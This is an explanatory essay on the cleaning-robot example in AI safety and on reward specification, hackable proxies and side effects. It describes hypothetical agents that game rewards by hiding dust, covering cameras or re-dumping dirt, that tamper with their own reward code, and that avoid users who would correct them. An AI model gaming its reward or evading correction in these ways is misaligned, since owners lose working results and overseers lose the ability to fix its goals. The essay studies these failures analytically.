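# The house-cleaning robot: is it hard in principle, or only in practice, to write down what a robot should do?

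## The cleaning robot example and the question it raises

The cleaning robot is a stock example in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing unintended harm. Somebody tells a robot to remove the dust from a room. A vase stands on the robot's shortest path, its instructions don't cover vases, and the robot knocks the vase over. Writers use the example to show that a goal that sounds simple is hard to write down in a form a machine can act on.

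People disagree about why it is hard to write down what a robot should do. Some think it is hard in principle, because people want so many things at once, and could list so few of them if asked, that no written rule will capture what they want. Others think the robot just has poor sensors and too short a list of instructions because its designers stopped too early, and they expect ordinary engineering to fix this. People also use the example to argue about the goals of far more capable AI systems.

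### How a reward function shapes what a robot does

The example is usually set in reinforcement learning, which trains machines by trial and error. At each moment the robot observes its situation (where it stands, what its camera shows, how full its bin is) and takes an action. A *reward function* is a rule that gives a numerical score to what the robot does or brings about. The robot's *policy* is its way of choosing an action in each situation. In the textbook case, the policy starts close to random, and a learning algorithm adjusts it over many attempts so that actions that led to high scores become more likely.

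Training aims to maximize the total reward over the whole job, so it can produce a policy that crosses an empty hallway, which earns nothing, to reach a dusty bedroom, which earns a lot. Designers often also discount later rewards by multiplying a reward *k* steps ahead by γ<sup>k</sup>, where γ is a number a little below 1, so the same dust is worth more if the robot removes it sooner.

*A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Sodhani, 2018) notes that the designer of such a system fixes the objective and leaves the steps open. That is most of the appeal, since training may find a better cleaning route than anyone had thought of. It is also why the robot breaks the vase. The reward function contains only the terms that somebody put into it, while a person cleaning a room draws on a lifetime of knowledge about vases, sleeping babies and other people's papers.

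People can supply a reward function in two ways. One is a *hand-specified reward*, which they write as code or a formula, for instance one point per unit of dust. Language models now help draft these rewards. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a procedure in which one language model plays the person with a stake in the task and another interviews it. The interview produces a few short Python functions, each measuring one thing, and the reward function is their weighted sum.

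A *learned reward*, by contrast, is one that a model infers from people's choices, demonstrations or surroundings. In one current form, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, grades videos of a robot at work. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of wrong grades. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave five out of five to a robot that was supposed to pull out a drawer but left it closed, and two out of five to a robot that had opened it. No one had written this mistake into the code, so reading the code would not have revealed it.

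### Where the example comes from

The example became standard in June 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined a robot that cleans up messes in an office with common cleaning tools. Their subject was accidents, by which they meant cases where a designer has one task in mind and the system does something harmful and unexpected. Much of the public discussion at the time concerned superintelligent machines. They thought it more productive to start from problems that researchers could already experiment on, and they listed five:

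- Negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: a robot that earns its reward for an office free of messes should not cover them up or disable its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should treat a stray phone differently from a stray candy wrapper, even though it can seldom ask whether anyone has lost something.
- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with mopping, but it must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
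- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong reward function, and the dispute over the cleaning robot is mostly about these two problems. Scalable oversight is a problem when designers can recognise good work but checking it often is impractical. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause accidents even when the reward function is right.

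Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the public announcement of the work, called all five problems "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems. Amodei and colleagues also anticipated the dispute. They thought bad reward functions probably had general causes that could be studied, and were not just individual designers' mistakes. For example, a robot's task is to bring about a clean office, but its camera gives it only a partial and imperfect view of the office, so designers have to reward an imperfect stand-in for a clean office. As evidence, they pointed to the many unrelated fields where reward hacking had turned up, but wrote only that this "suggests" a deep problem.

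### Final and instrumental goals

Understanding the dispute also requires a distinction from philosophy between *final goals*, which are wanted for their own sake, and *instrumental goals*, which are wanted only as a means to a final goal. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* makes the matching distinction between kinds of value.) The philosopher Bostrom (2012) uses tax returns as an example in *The Superintelligent Will*. Hardly anybody has a drive to fill one in, but people do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of the things they do care about.

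Dust is much like the tax return. The owner of a dusty room probably wants to breathe easily, or to have guests without embarrassment, and removing dust is a means to that end. The amount of visible dust is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants. A function that rewards dust removal treats the means as the end. The owner would stop removing dust once it no longer served their purpose, but nothing in the reward function makes the robot stop.

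### The two-route example

A small example shows where the problem with the vase arises. Suppose a room holds 10 units of dust. The robot earns 1 point for each unit it removes and loses 0.1 points for each minute it takes. It can clean the whole room by either of two routes.

| Route | Dust removed | Minutes | Vase | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 4 | broken | 10 − 0.4 = 9.6 |
| Long | 10 | 6 | intact | 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 |

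Training favours the short route because it scores 0.2 points higher for saving two minutes, which the owner would gladly have waited. The score doesn't include the vase, so breaking it makes no difference. Amodei and colleagues describe this as a general pattern. If a reward function covers only one aspect of a room, it gives no weight to the others, and a robot may then cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task.

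The designer can fix this by subtracting a penalty *p* for breaking the vase. The short route then scores 9.6 − *p*, which is less than the other route's 9.4 whenever *p* is greater than 0.2. The designer does not need to know what the vase is worth, since penalties of 0.3 and 300 lead to the same choice between these two routes. Anyone who thinks of the vase can protect it with a line of code, so if the example reveals a deeper difficulty, it must concern harms that designers fail to think of or do not know how to weigh.

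### Three questions inside the word "hard"

People who say it is hard to give a robot its goal may be answering any of three questions. Does a correct reward function exist? If so, can people find it and write it down? If they only come close, how much harm does a nearly correct one do when a robot pursues it strongly? These questions are separate because someone can believe that a correct reward function exists but doubt that people can write it down, or accept that every written reward function is slightly wrong but doubt that the errors matter much.

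A right reward function exists for any single fixed way of behaving, or policy, and *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how to build it. The robot gets +1 whenever it takes the action that the desired policy would take in its situation, and −1 otherwise. In the two-route example, that means +1 for every step along the long route. This doesn't make the function any easier to write, because the designer must first know the right action in every situation, and a designer who knew that would have little need for a reward function.

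*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks with more than one acceptable behaviour cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the present situation and action. In a household version of one of its cases, the owner wants the robot to mop either the kitchen or the hall and vacuum the other. For both acceptable plans to come out best, mopping and vacuuming must earn the same in the kitchen, and they must earn the same in the hall. But under any such rewards, mopping both rooms scores just as well, and the owner did not want that. Abel and colleagues also drew tasks at random in tiny environments, most with four situations and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the tasks had no reward function that expressed them. They showed too that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of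 several environments but none that works in all of them, which should interest anyone who sells one robot to many homes.

Memory solves the problem of the two rooms. If the reward function can take account of which tool the robot used in the first room, it can pay for using the other tool in the second. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out how far this goes. They started from a person's preferences over whole histories of events and asked what those preferences must be like for a reward function to match them exactly. Four conditions are enough if the reward may depend on the entire history:

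- The person can compare any two prospects, if only to be indifferent between them.
- The preferences do not run in a circle.
- A preference for one prospect over another survives when a coin flip might replace either of them with the same third prospect.
- For any prospect that ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

Given these four conditions, the designer can reward the robot at each step by the amount that step adds to the value of the history so far. But such a reward may require a memory of everything that has happened. To avoid this, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, roughly that putting the same experience before two possible futures only scales the strength of the preference between them. With all five conditions, a reward function that depends only on the latest step is enough.

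Real householders may well fail the condition about comparing prospects. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single number cannot represent goals that a person cannot compare or cannot measure on one scale. An owner might be unable to rank a spotless kitchen against an undisturbed nap, yet not be indifferent between them, and for that owner no reward function is exactly right. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats the result of Abel and colleagues as a limit on one notation for goals. That seems sensible, since the owner's wish about the two rooms was clear even though it did not fit the notation.

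Whether people can write down the right reward function is a different question, and Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021) helps by distinguishing three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is a full description of what the designer wants, for example that a robot should move a mug across a room in good time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification is what the designer actually puts into the system, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a certain distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot turns out to do. Amodei and colleagues grant that a reward function equivalent to the true objective always exists in terms of the robot's own actions and observations, but they warn that it is often "prohibitively hard to use in practice". Conscious Entities' *rules for robots* (2016), an early blog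 reply, went further, concluding that nobody could state how people want an office arranged in all circumstances without a human level of understanding. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes rather than shows that the true reward is too complex to codify exactly. That may be so, but much of the dispute is over whether it holds for something as modest as cleaning a house.

A nearly right reward function can do more harm when a robot pursues it strongly, because a better search finds more routes. A clumsy robot that finds only the long route will never touch the vase, but with the same reward function, it will break the vase once it discovers the short route in training.

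*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a robot on a simulated floor of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a bin. A simple sensor counted the squares that did not look dirty, and the robot could raise the count either by carrying dirt to the bin or by throwing a rug over it. A small neural network trained on this count alone scored 23 out of a possible 24, with 20 of those points coming from squares that were clean to begin with. It delivered no dirt to the bin, so by the owner's standard it failed completely. When Osei added demonstrations of proper cleaning and penalties for covering dirt and for ending the job with dirt still in hand, the robot stopped using the rug and delivered two of the four patches. The penalties were easy to write because Osei had designed the loopholes.

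*CriticHack* (2026) reports a milder outcome for a robot learning a drawer task. Training on a flawed learned reward called Robometer made the robot succeed more often, but also made it act on the wrong object more often. Training on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete raised success at least as much without adding to those errors. The rate of wrong-object failures was about 9 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the simulator's record. Rudner and Toner expect the damage from such flaws to stay limited as long as machine learning does simple, narrow jobs, because people usually notice the fault quickly.

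### Principled and practical difficulties

An obstacle to giving the robot its goal is a *principled difficulty* if it would remain even if the people writing the reward function had unlimited time, sensors and computing power. Otherwise it is a *practical difficulty*, which more effort, better sensors or better tools would remove.

The missing vase penalty is a practical difficulty, since one line of code can add it. The two-room problem is also practical, because it disappears once the reward function can take past events into account. But when the owner cannot decide whether the kitchen or the nap matters more, the difficulty is one of principle, because no sensor or budget can supply a ranking that the owner does not have.

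This test differs from a similar-sounding remark by Amodei and colleagues, who say that a wrong reward function leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". They are imagining unlimited training on a fixed reward function. In the two-route example, more training only makes the robot more reliable at breaking the vase. The test makes the far more generous assumption of unlimited work on the reward function itself, so many problems that no amount of training would fix still count as practical. By this definition, a reward function that would take a thousand years to write poses only a practical difficulty, even if nobody ever overcomes it.

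## Writing a measure of cleanliness

### Paying for dirt collected

A designer who wants a clean room has to choose something to score. One obvious candidate is the weight of the dirt in the robot's bin, which a cheap scale can measure. Russell and Norvig (1995) warned against this choice in a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence*, long a standard textbook. If success is measured by the amount of dirt cleaned up, they wrote, some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a later version, recorded in the reader's notes *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, a vacuum cleaner repeatedly dumps the dirt it has collected and cleans it up again.

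The reward function in the two-route example has the same loophole. Suppose the robot needs 2 minutes to tip its 10 units of dust onto the floor and collect them again. Each cycle earns 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 points, which is more than the 9.6 points for cleaning the room by the short route. In an hour, the robot could clean the room in 4 minutes and spend the other 56 minutes on 28 cycles, for a total of 284 points. If it cleaned the room once by the long route and stopped, it would earn 9.4.

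The designer can stop the cycles by subtracting a point for every unit that leaves the bin. A cycle then earns 10 − 10 − 0.2 = −0.2 points, so the robot scores higher by stopping. But this doesn't prevent the 1995 version of the trick, since a scale can't distinguish household dust from soil the robot fetched from the garden. Russell and Norvig advised measuring how clean the floor is, though they admitted that this is harder than weighing dirt.

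### Scoring the dust that is visible

Suppose the designer scores how clean the floor is. At the end of the job, a camera photographs the room, and the robot loses 1 point for each unit of dust visible in the photo. It still loses 0.1 points for each minute it worked.

| What the robot does | Minutes | Dust still in the room | Dust the camera sees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
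| Cleans by the long route | 6 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Cleans by the short route | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Sweeps the dust under the rug | 3 | 10 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Covers the camera | 1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |

The robot can no longer raise its score by fetching soil from the garden, but it can by sweeping dust under the rug, which saves a minute and looks the same to the camera as removing the dust. Covering the camera raises the score even more, if the robot can do that in a minute. Amodei and colleagues add that a robot might hide whenever people are around, so that nobody can tell it about new messes.

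Dust swept under the rug is a practical difficulty. A sensor that detected it would lower the score for sweeping it there from −0.3 to −10.3, and a designer with unlimited sensors could count the dust everywhere in the house. Counting any floor the camera can't see as dirty would remove the reward for covering the lens, but a robot could still hold a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera.

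### Tampering with the score

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between tampering with a reward function and tampering with its input. A robot tampers with its reward function if it changes the program that calculates the score, or interferes with the feedback that people use to correct that program. For instance, a robot that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update that always gives the maximum score. This example is hypothetical, but some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves. A capable enough system could use that bug to set its own score.

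A robot tampers with the input if it leaves the program alone but gives it false information. Showing the camera a photograph of a clean floor is an example, even though the camera accurately records the photograph. Everitt and colleagues judge tampering by whether the image still depends on the dust in the way the designer intended. By that standard, sweeping dust under the rug could also count as input tampering. Tipping out the bin is different, because the scale gives the right weight throughout and the designer has chosen a bad thing to weigh.

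Everitt and colleagues propose a remedy for each kind of tampering. To stop a robot from rewriting its reward function, its designers can make it judge every plan by its current reward function. A plan to rewrite that function and then sit idle leaves the floor dirty, so it scores badly. But such a robot may also have a reason to stop its owner from correcting a mistaken reward function, so the remedy also requires the robot to plan as if its reward function will never change.

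A small grid world illustrates the difference. The agent should gather diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and a visit to the user corrects the mistake. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent changes its own settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn points, then collects both. An agent that judges plans by its present reward function, but accounts for future changes to it, avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores those future changes has no reason to avoid the user or change its settings, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

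One proposed remedy for input tampering is to score the robot's internal estimate of the room's state instead of the camera image. A robot that has covered its camera should still estimate that 10 units of dust are on the floor, so covering the camera does not raise its score. The remedy works only if designers can read the robot's estimates correctly and the robot's observations sometimes show how the cleaning is going.

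If these remedies work, tampering is a practical difficulty. Everitt and colleagues argue that their designs would keep working however capable the agent became, under assumptions including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. They left the task of turning the designs into algorithms that run at scale to later work. They also say that a robot with no reason to tamper may still have a bad reward function.

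### When a proxy is hackable

Each repair so far has closed one loophole. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy has no loopholes at all. They compare a proxy with the true reward, meaning the function that scores what the owner really wants. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies that it ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other way. In symbols, write J(π) for the score that a policy π can expect on average. The proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies π and π′,

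J<sub>true</sub>(π) < J<sub>true</sub>(π′) while J<sub>proxy</sub>(π) > J<sub>proxy</sub>(π′).

A robot that switched from π′ to π would then raise its proxy score but serve the owner less well. A proxy can give two policies the same score even when the owner prefers one of them, and still be unhackable.

Their main example is a robot that chooses which rooms to clean in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room earns a fixed number of points, and the reward is the sum of these points. The table shows four pairs of reward functions, with the points for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen in that order.

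| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | Whenever one set of rooms has the higher proxy score, it is truly worth at least as much |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | By the proxy, the attic alone (1) beats the bedroom and kitchen together (0), which are truly worth 2 against 1 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are truly worth more than any one |
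| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | By the proxy, the attic and bedroom (2) beat the kitchen alone (1), which is truly worth 3 against 2.5 |

In the first row, the designer can forget the kitchen without harm, but forgetting the bedroom as well makes the proxy hackable. Treating all rooms as equal is safe when the kitchen is worth 2 and unsafe when it is worth 3. Skalse and colleagues looked for a simple rule about which details a designer may leave out, and found only a rough one: the omitted details should not together outweigh any single detail that the proxy includes. To be certain, the designer has to compare every set of rooms with every other, even in this simplified house, where the designer can only get the value of a clean room wrong and the robot can't break anything. Three rooms give 8 sets and 28 pairs, while ten rooms give 1,024 sets and more than half a million pairs.

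### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The two safe proxies in the table are safe only because the robot follows a fixed plan. If the robot may also act at random, the proxy in the first row, which gives no points for the kitchen, becomes hackable. One policy is to flip a coin, clean the attic if it lands heads, and otherwise do nothing. Another is to always clean the kitchen. The proxy gives the coin-flipping policy 0.5 points on average and the kitchen policy none, but the kitchen policy has the higher true reward, 1 compared with an average of 0.5.

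Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. Among all *stochastic* policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same score. A trivial proxy is safe but useless, since it gives the robot no reason to clean.

The proof depends on a policy's expected score being a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each situation. The weight on each reward is how often the policy takes that action in that situation, with later occasions counting for less if the designer discounts them. One can therefore picture each policy as a point on a map, with these weights as its coordinates, and a reward function as an even slope across the map. Policies with equal scores lie along straight contour lines.

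If the proxy slopes in even a slightly different direction from the true reward, their contour lines cross, so some direction leads uphill on the proxy and downhill on the true reward. A robot that can mix its actions in any proportion can take a small step in any direction, including that one. The only exceptions are when the two slopes point the same way or one of them is flat.

A small difference between the proxy and the true reward is enough to make the slopes differ. Suppose that cleaning the bedroom and cleaning the kitchen are each truly worth 1 point, and that the proxy gives 1 for the bedroom and 0.9 for the kitchen. A robot that cleans each room half the time scores 1 by the true reward and 0.95 by the proxy. If it instead cleans the bedroom 59.5% of the time and the kitchen 40%, its proxy score rises to 0.955 and its true score falls to 0.995, so the proxy is hackable by the definition.

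Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if one considers only policies that score close to the best possible, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. This is because each set still contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

A finite set of policies is different because its points have gaps between them, so two slopes can differ and still put every pair of points in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy then exists by gradually turning the slope of the true reward. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so stopping at the first tie gives a reward that differs from the true one but doesn't reverse any pair.

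*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error in this result. The guarantee fails if all the points lie on a single line, because a slope along a line can only rise, fall or stay level. This happens in the two-route example if the robot has only two policies, since two points always lie on a line. Any reward function must then rank the routes as the owner does, tie them, or reverse the owner's ranking, and the original scores of 9.6 and 9.4 reverse it.

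The same work extends the theorem from reward functions to a robot's model of its surroundings. Even with a perfect reward function, a robot that predicts the results of its actions with an imperfect simulation can rank two policies in the wrong order. The proof shows that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Limiting the robot to a finite set of policies doesn't give a similar guarantee of safety here.

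### How much hackability matters

The theorem describes a difficulty in principle, since no amount of work on an imperfect proxy will make it unhackable over all stochastic policies. But the difficulty may be very small. In the example with the bedroom and kitchen, the loss was 0.005 points, and a robot that kept training until it reached the highest proxy score would clean both rooms every time, as the owner wants.

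Skalse and colleagues call their definition "strict, arguably too strict". It counts any reversed pair of policies, however small the loss and however unlikely the robot is to find them. It also treats dangerous and usually harmless cases alike. A policy with a high proxy score and a low true score is dangerous because training pushes the robot towards it. The robot will probably never find a complicated policy with a low proxy score and a high true score in training, so such a policy is usually harmless. Their example of the harmless case is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that later definitions could ignore small losses, or weight each reversed pair by how likely it is to come up in training.

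They also write that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that with some care, people had so far usually avoided reward hacking in practice. As evidence of how often it happens, they cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine simulated settings and found that training led to reward hacking in five.

Despite these cautions, Skalse and colleagues suggest that even a reward function for a narrow task like cleaning must encode broad human values or risk being hacked. A reward function that covers only cleaning is a proxy for everything the owner cares about, so it is certain to be hackable. The theorem supports the word "risk", but it doesn't show that the risk is large for a robot that can do little besides vacuum. To show that, one would need to know which policies the robot can find and how much harm they do.

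*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a definition of reward hacking that does take account of what a robot is likely to do. Designers usually choose a proxy with some ordinary pattern of behaviour in mind, which the paper calls the *base policy*. In one example, a designer who wants shorter commutes rewards a high average speed. Among ordinary human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so the proxy looks sensible. The definition therefore requires only that a proxy correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that come up under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a robot optimizes the proxy and ends up with less true reward than the base policy would have earned.

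The rug example fits this definition well. When ordinary people clean, a floor with less visible dust nearly always has less dust altogether, because people seldom sweep dust under rugs. So visible dust is a reasonable proxy for total dust. The correlation breaks down only when a robot looks for the fastest way to get dust out of sight.

The definition also suggests that designers can reduce hacking by subtracting from the proxy score a penalty that grows as the robot's behaviour departs from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy score minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. The stronger the correlation, the smaller the penalty needs to be. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, which compares the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy reaches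 each situation and acts in a given way there. This version prevented hacking more effectively in their experiments, which included traffic control and blood glucose regulation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) goes further by training a robot against a set of plausible proxies, all sufficiently correlated with the true reward.

Penalizing the robot for cleaning differently from a person discourages it from sweeping dust under the rug, but also from taking a better route that no person has thought of. That seems acceptable in a house, where ordinary cleaning is good enough, but less so for a task that people do badly or can't do at all.

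### What a reward function can express

All of this assumes that a true reward exists for the proxy to approximate. One always exists, because a reward could be given for exactly the actions the designer wants, but to write it down the designer has to know those actions already.

Such a function also gives poor guidance to an imperfect robot, because a wrong turn would count against it as much as a broken vase. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that this matters because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy. The robot will usually end up with an imperfect policy, so the reward function needs to rank those correctly too.

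That is a much harder test, even in a tiny world. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two situations and two actions, which allows four fixed policies. Four policies can be ordered in 24 ways, but reward functions that depend only on the present situation and action can produce just 12 of those orderings.

Abel and colleagues showed that reward functions of this kind, called *Markov* rewards, also fail to express some rankings of policies and some rankings of histories. Besides the two rooms, they give the example of an agent on a grid that may move in any of the four directions as long as it always moves in the same one. An owner might want a floor-polishing robot to do this so that the streaks match. No Markov reward function ranks those four policies above all the others, because the robot's position on the grid doesn't show which way it has been moving.

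Some tasks become expressible if the acceptable plans only have to beat the unacceptable ones and don't have to be equally good. Suppose the owner wants the robot to mop at least one of two rooms, and doesn't mind whether it mops or vacuums the other. No Markov reward function can make the three acceptable plans equally good without making the fourth plan, vacuuming both rooms, just as good. But the designer can make all three beat the fourth by giving more points for mopping than for vacuuming. This doesn't help in the earlier two-room case, because its two acceptable plans together always earn the same total as its two unacceptable ones.

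Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that take a description of the environment and the task and either produce a suitable Markov reward function or report that none exists. The designer still has to supply the description, including a list of acceptable policies or a ranking, and for a real house that is most of the work.

Skalse and Abate found further limits. They proved that when people have several goals and a rule for combining them, a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking only if the rule is a weighted sum. This excludes rules a householder might well want, such as judging the robot by its worst result in any room, or counting how many rooms reach a set standard. It also excludes strict priorities. Suppose an owner cares about time only when the vase is equally safe either way, and the designer sets the penalty for breaking it at 300 points. If the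 short route carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the vase, the expected penalty is 0.03 points, and the robot will take that risk to save two minutes worth 0.2 points. A larger penalty only lowers the level of risk at which this happens.

A preference for reliability causes a similar problem. An owner may prefer a robot that always earns 5 points to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the erratic robot averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards cannot capture this kind of caution about total points. They usually can't capture instructions about what a robot must be *able* to do either. For example, an owner might tell a robot that has to recharge, "You should always be able to return to the start", but whether the robot has obeyed depends partly on journeys it could have made but didn't.

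Researchers have found other ways to write down goals. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a designer with several reward numbers instead of one can pick out any set of fixed policies, which covers both the two rooms and the polished floor. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) deals with strict priorities, such as those of an owner who would accept no gamble with the vase, however good the odds. Such preferences break one of the conditions that Bowling and colleagues needed for a single reward number. The paper works out when they call for two numbers, with the second used only to break ties in the first, and shows that the best policies keep many of the convenient properties they have under an ordinary reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* describes recent work that uses a running total of past rewards to express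 goals such as keeping a quantity within a range.

The limits hold in principle if the reward must be a single number that depends only on the present moment. Without that requirement, they are largely practical. Designers have a reason to impose it, because many standard methods for planning and learning rely on rewards of this form. A reward that can depend on everything the robot has ever done is also much harder to learn from, since the number of possible histories grows enormously with their length.

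## Listing what the robot must not damage

A robot with a perfect measure of dust could still break the vase. Amodei and colleagues attribute such side effects to a reward function that covers one aspect of the surroundings and so "may implicitly express indifference" to the rest, which leads the robot to behave as if the owner had said that vases don't matter.

A designer could add a penalty for damaging each thing the owner wants kept intact, such as the vase in the two-route example. Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer can do this for everything else the robot might damage, such as an electrical socket it could short out or a wall it could scrape. They suggest that the designer really wants to write something closer to an instruction to do the task "subject to common-sense constraints". They also expect unplanned changes to be bad on average, because people may already have arranged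 their surroundings roughly as they like them.

A list must also leave the robot free to work. The textbook section *Social Impact* describes a delivery robot that should not run over cats but may be unable to avoid ants if it works outdoors. A penalty for harming any animal would keep the robot indoors, so the designer has to decide which animals count.

### How quickly a list becomes incomplete

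Suppose a house contains 50 fragile objects and the designer has a 98% chance of remembering each one. If these chances are independent, the list is complete with probability 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%. On average, one object is missing. For a 90% chance of a complete list, the designer would need about a 99.8% chance of remembering each object.

Raising the penalties on the other 49 objects, even from 3 points to 3 million, does not protect the missing one. If the missing object stands on the short route in the two-route example, that route still scores 9.6 and the long one 9.4, because the robot touches no listed object on either route.

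Penalizing damage to one object can lead the robot to damage another. Suppose a third route takes 5 minutes, knocks over a glass lamp that nobody listed, and scores 9.5. Before the designer lists the vase, the robot takes the 4-minute route and breaks the vase. Once the designer adds a 300-point penalty for breaking the vase, the 5-minute route scores highest, and the robot breaks the lamp instead.

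Real homes hold far more than 50 objects. *Life at Home in the Twenty-First Century* (Arnold, Graesch and colleagues, 2017) documents the possessions of 32 Los Angeles families, recorded between 2001 and 2005. In the first home they analysed, the researchers counted 2,260 visible possessions in two bedrooms and a living room, leaving out anything in drawers or behind other things (quoted in MetaFilter's *A Culture of Clutter*). A designer who remembered 98% of them would miss about 45. New objects also arrive after the designer has finished the list. In an example from Sodhani, an employee brings a small plant to the office, and a cleaning robot that has never seen a plant throws it out.

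These figures make lists look worse than they are. Most possessions aren't fragile, and a designer can cover hundreds of objects with one line about glass and china, if the robot can recognise those materials. Also, an omitted object is in danger only if breaking it helps the robot. If that is true of one fragile object in twenty, a house with 50 fragile objects and a list that covers 98% of them would lose an average of 50 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.05 objects, or one for every twenty houses. A manufacturer might accept that rate for ornaments but not for gas pipes.

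### When an incomplete list makes the owner worse off

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when pursuing an incomplete reward function does more harm than good. It models the state of the world as L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something a person values. The person's welfare U rises with every attribute. Raising any attribute uses up some of a shared limit, written C(s) ≤ 0 for a state s, and lowering any attribute frees some, so the person cannot have everything. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

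The robot's reward function covers only some of the attributes. The robot changes the world gradually, and the model assumes that its reward eventually reaches the highest value the limit allows, or rises forever if there is no highest value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward it only for the first two. Total welfare rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting point. The same happens whichever two of the four they choose.

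A household version needs only two attributes, hours of vacuuming and hours of quiet. Suppose the owner is home for 10 hours a day, and the robot can divide that time between vacuuming and staying quiet. Suppose also that the owner's welfare is the square root of the vacuuming hours plus the square root of the quiet hours, so each extra hour of either is worth less than the one before.

| Hours of vacuuming | Hours of quiet | Owner's welfare |
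|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the reward function counts only vacuuming, the robot improves the owner's life for the first few hours and then makes it worse, ending in the bottom row. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if such a process settles, every unmentioned attribute will be at its minimum. This is because if any quiet remained, the robot could trade some of it for more vacuuming and get more reward, so the process would not have settled. They add that this outcome need not be bad in itself.

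Their second theorem gives the conditions under which it is bad. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if the owner's gain from further increases in each attribute, relative to what they use up, shrinks toward zero and two technical assumptions are met. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must have a low enough floor. Then, for any level of welfare, there is a floor low enough that the robot will push welfare below that level. This is true however the robot searches and whichever attributes the designer included, as long as at least one is missing.

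In the table, the owner's welfare never falls below 3.16 because quiet cannot fall below zero hours. An unmentioned attribute that can get far worse, such as the owner's health, would allow a much greater loss.

A real house meets only some of these conditions. Any reward function for cleaning omits things the owner values, and several of them compete with cleaning for time, electricity or floor space. In the two-route example, protecting the vase takes two minutes of the robot's time. But the model assumes that lowering any attribute frees something useful to the robot, and breaking a vase on a high shelf frees nothing. The attributes also differ in how far they can fall, from the loss of a single vase to a house fire that can destroy nearly everything the owner has.

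The assumption of unlimited pursuit fits an ordinary cleaning robot worst. Once the robot has removed the 10 units of dust, it can gain only a few saved minutes. The theorem therefore applies better to a robot with an open-ended goal and many ways to pursue it than to a vacuum cleaner.

### Remedies, and an objection to the model

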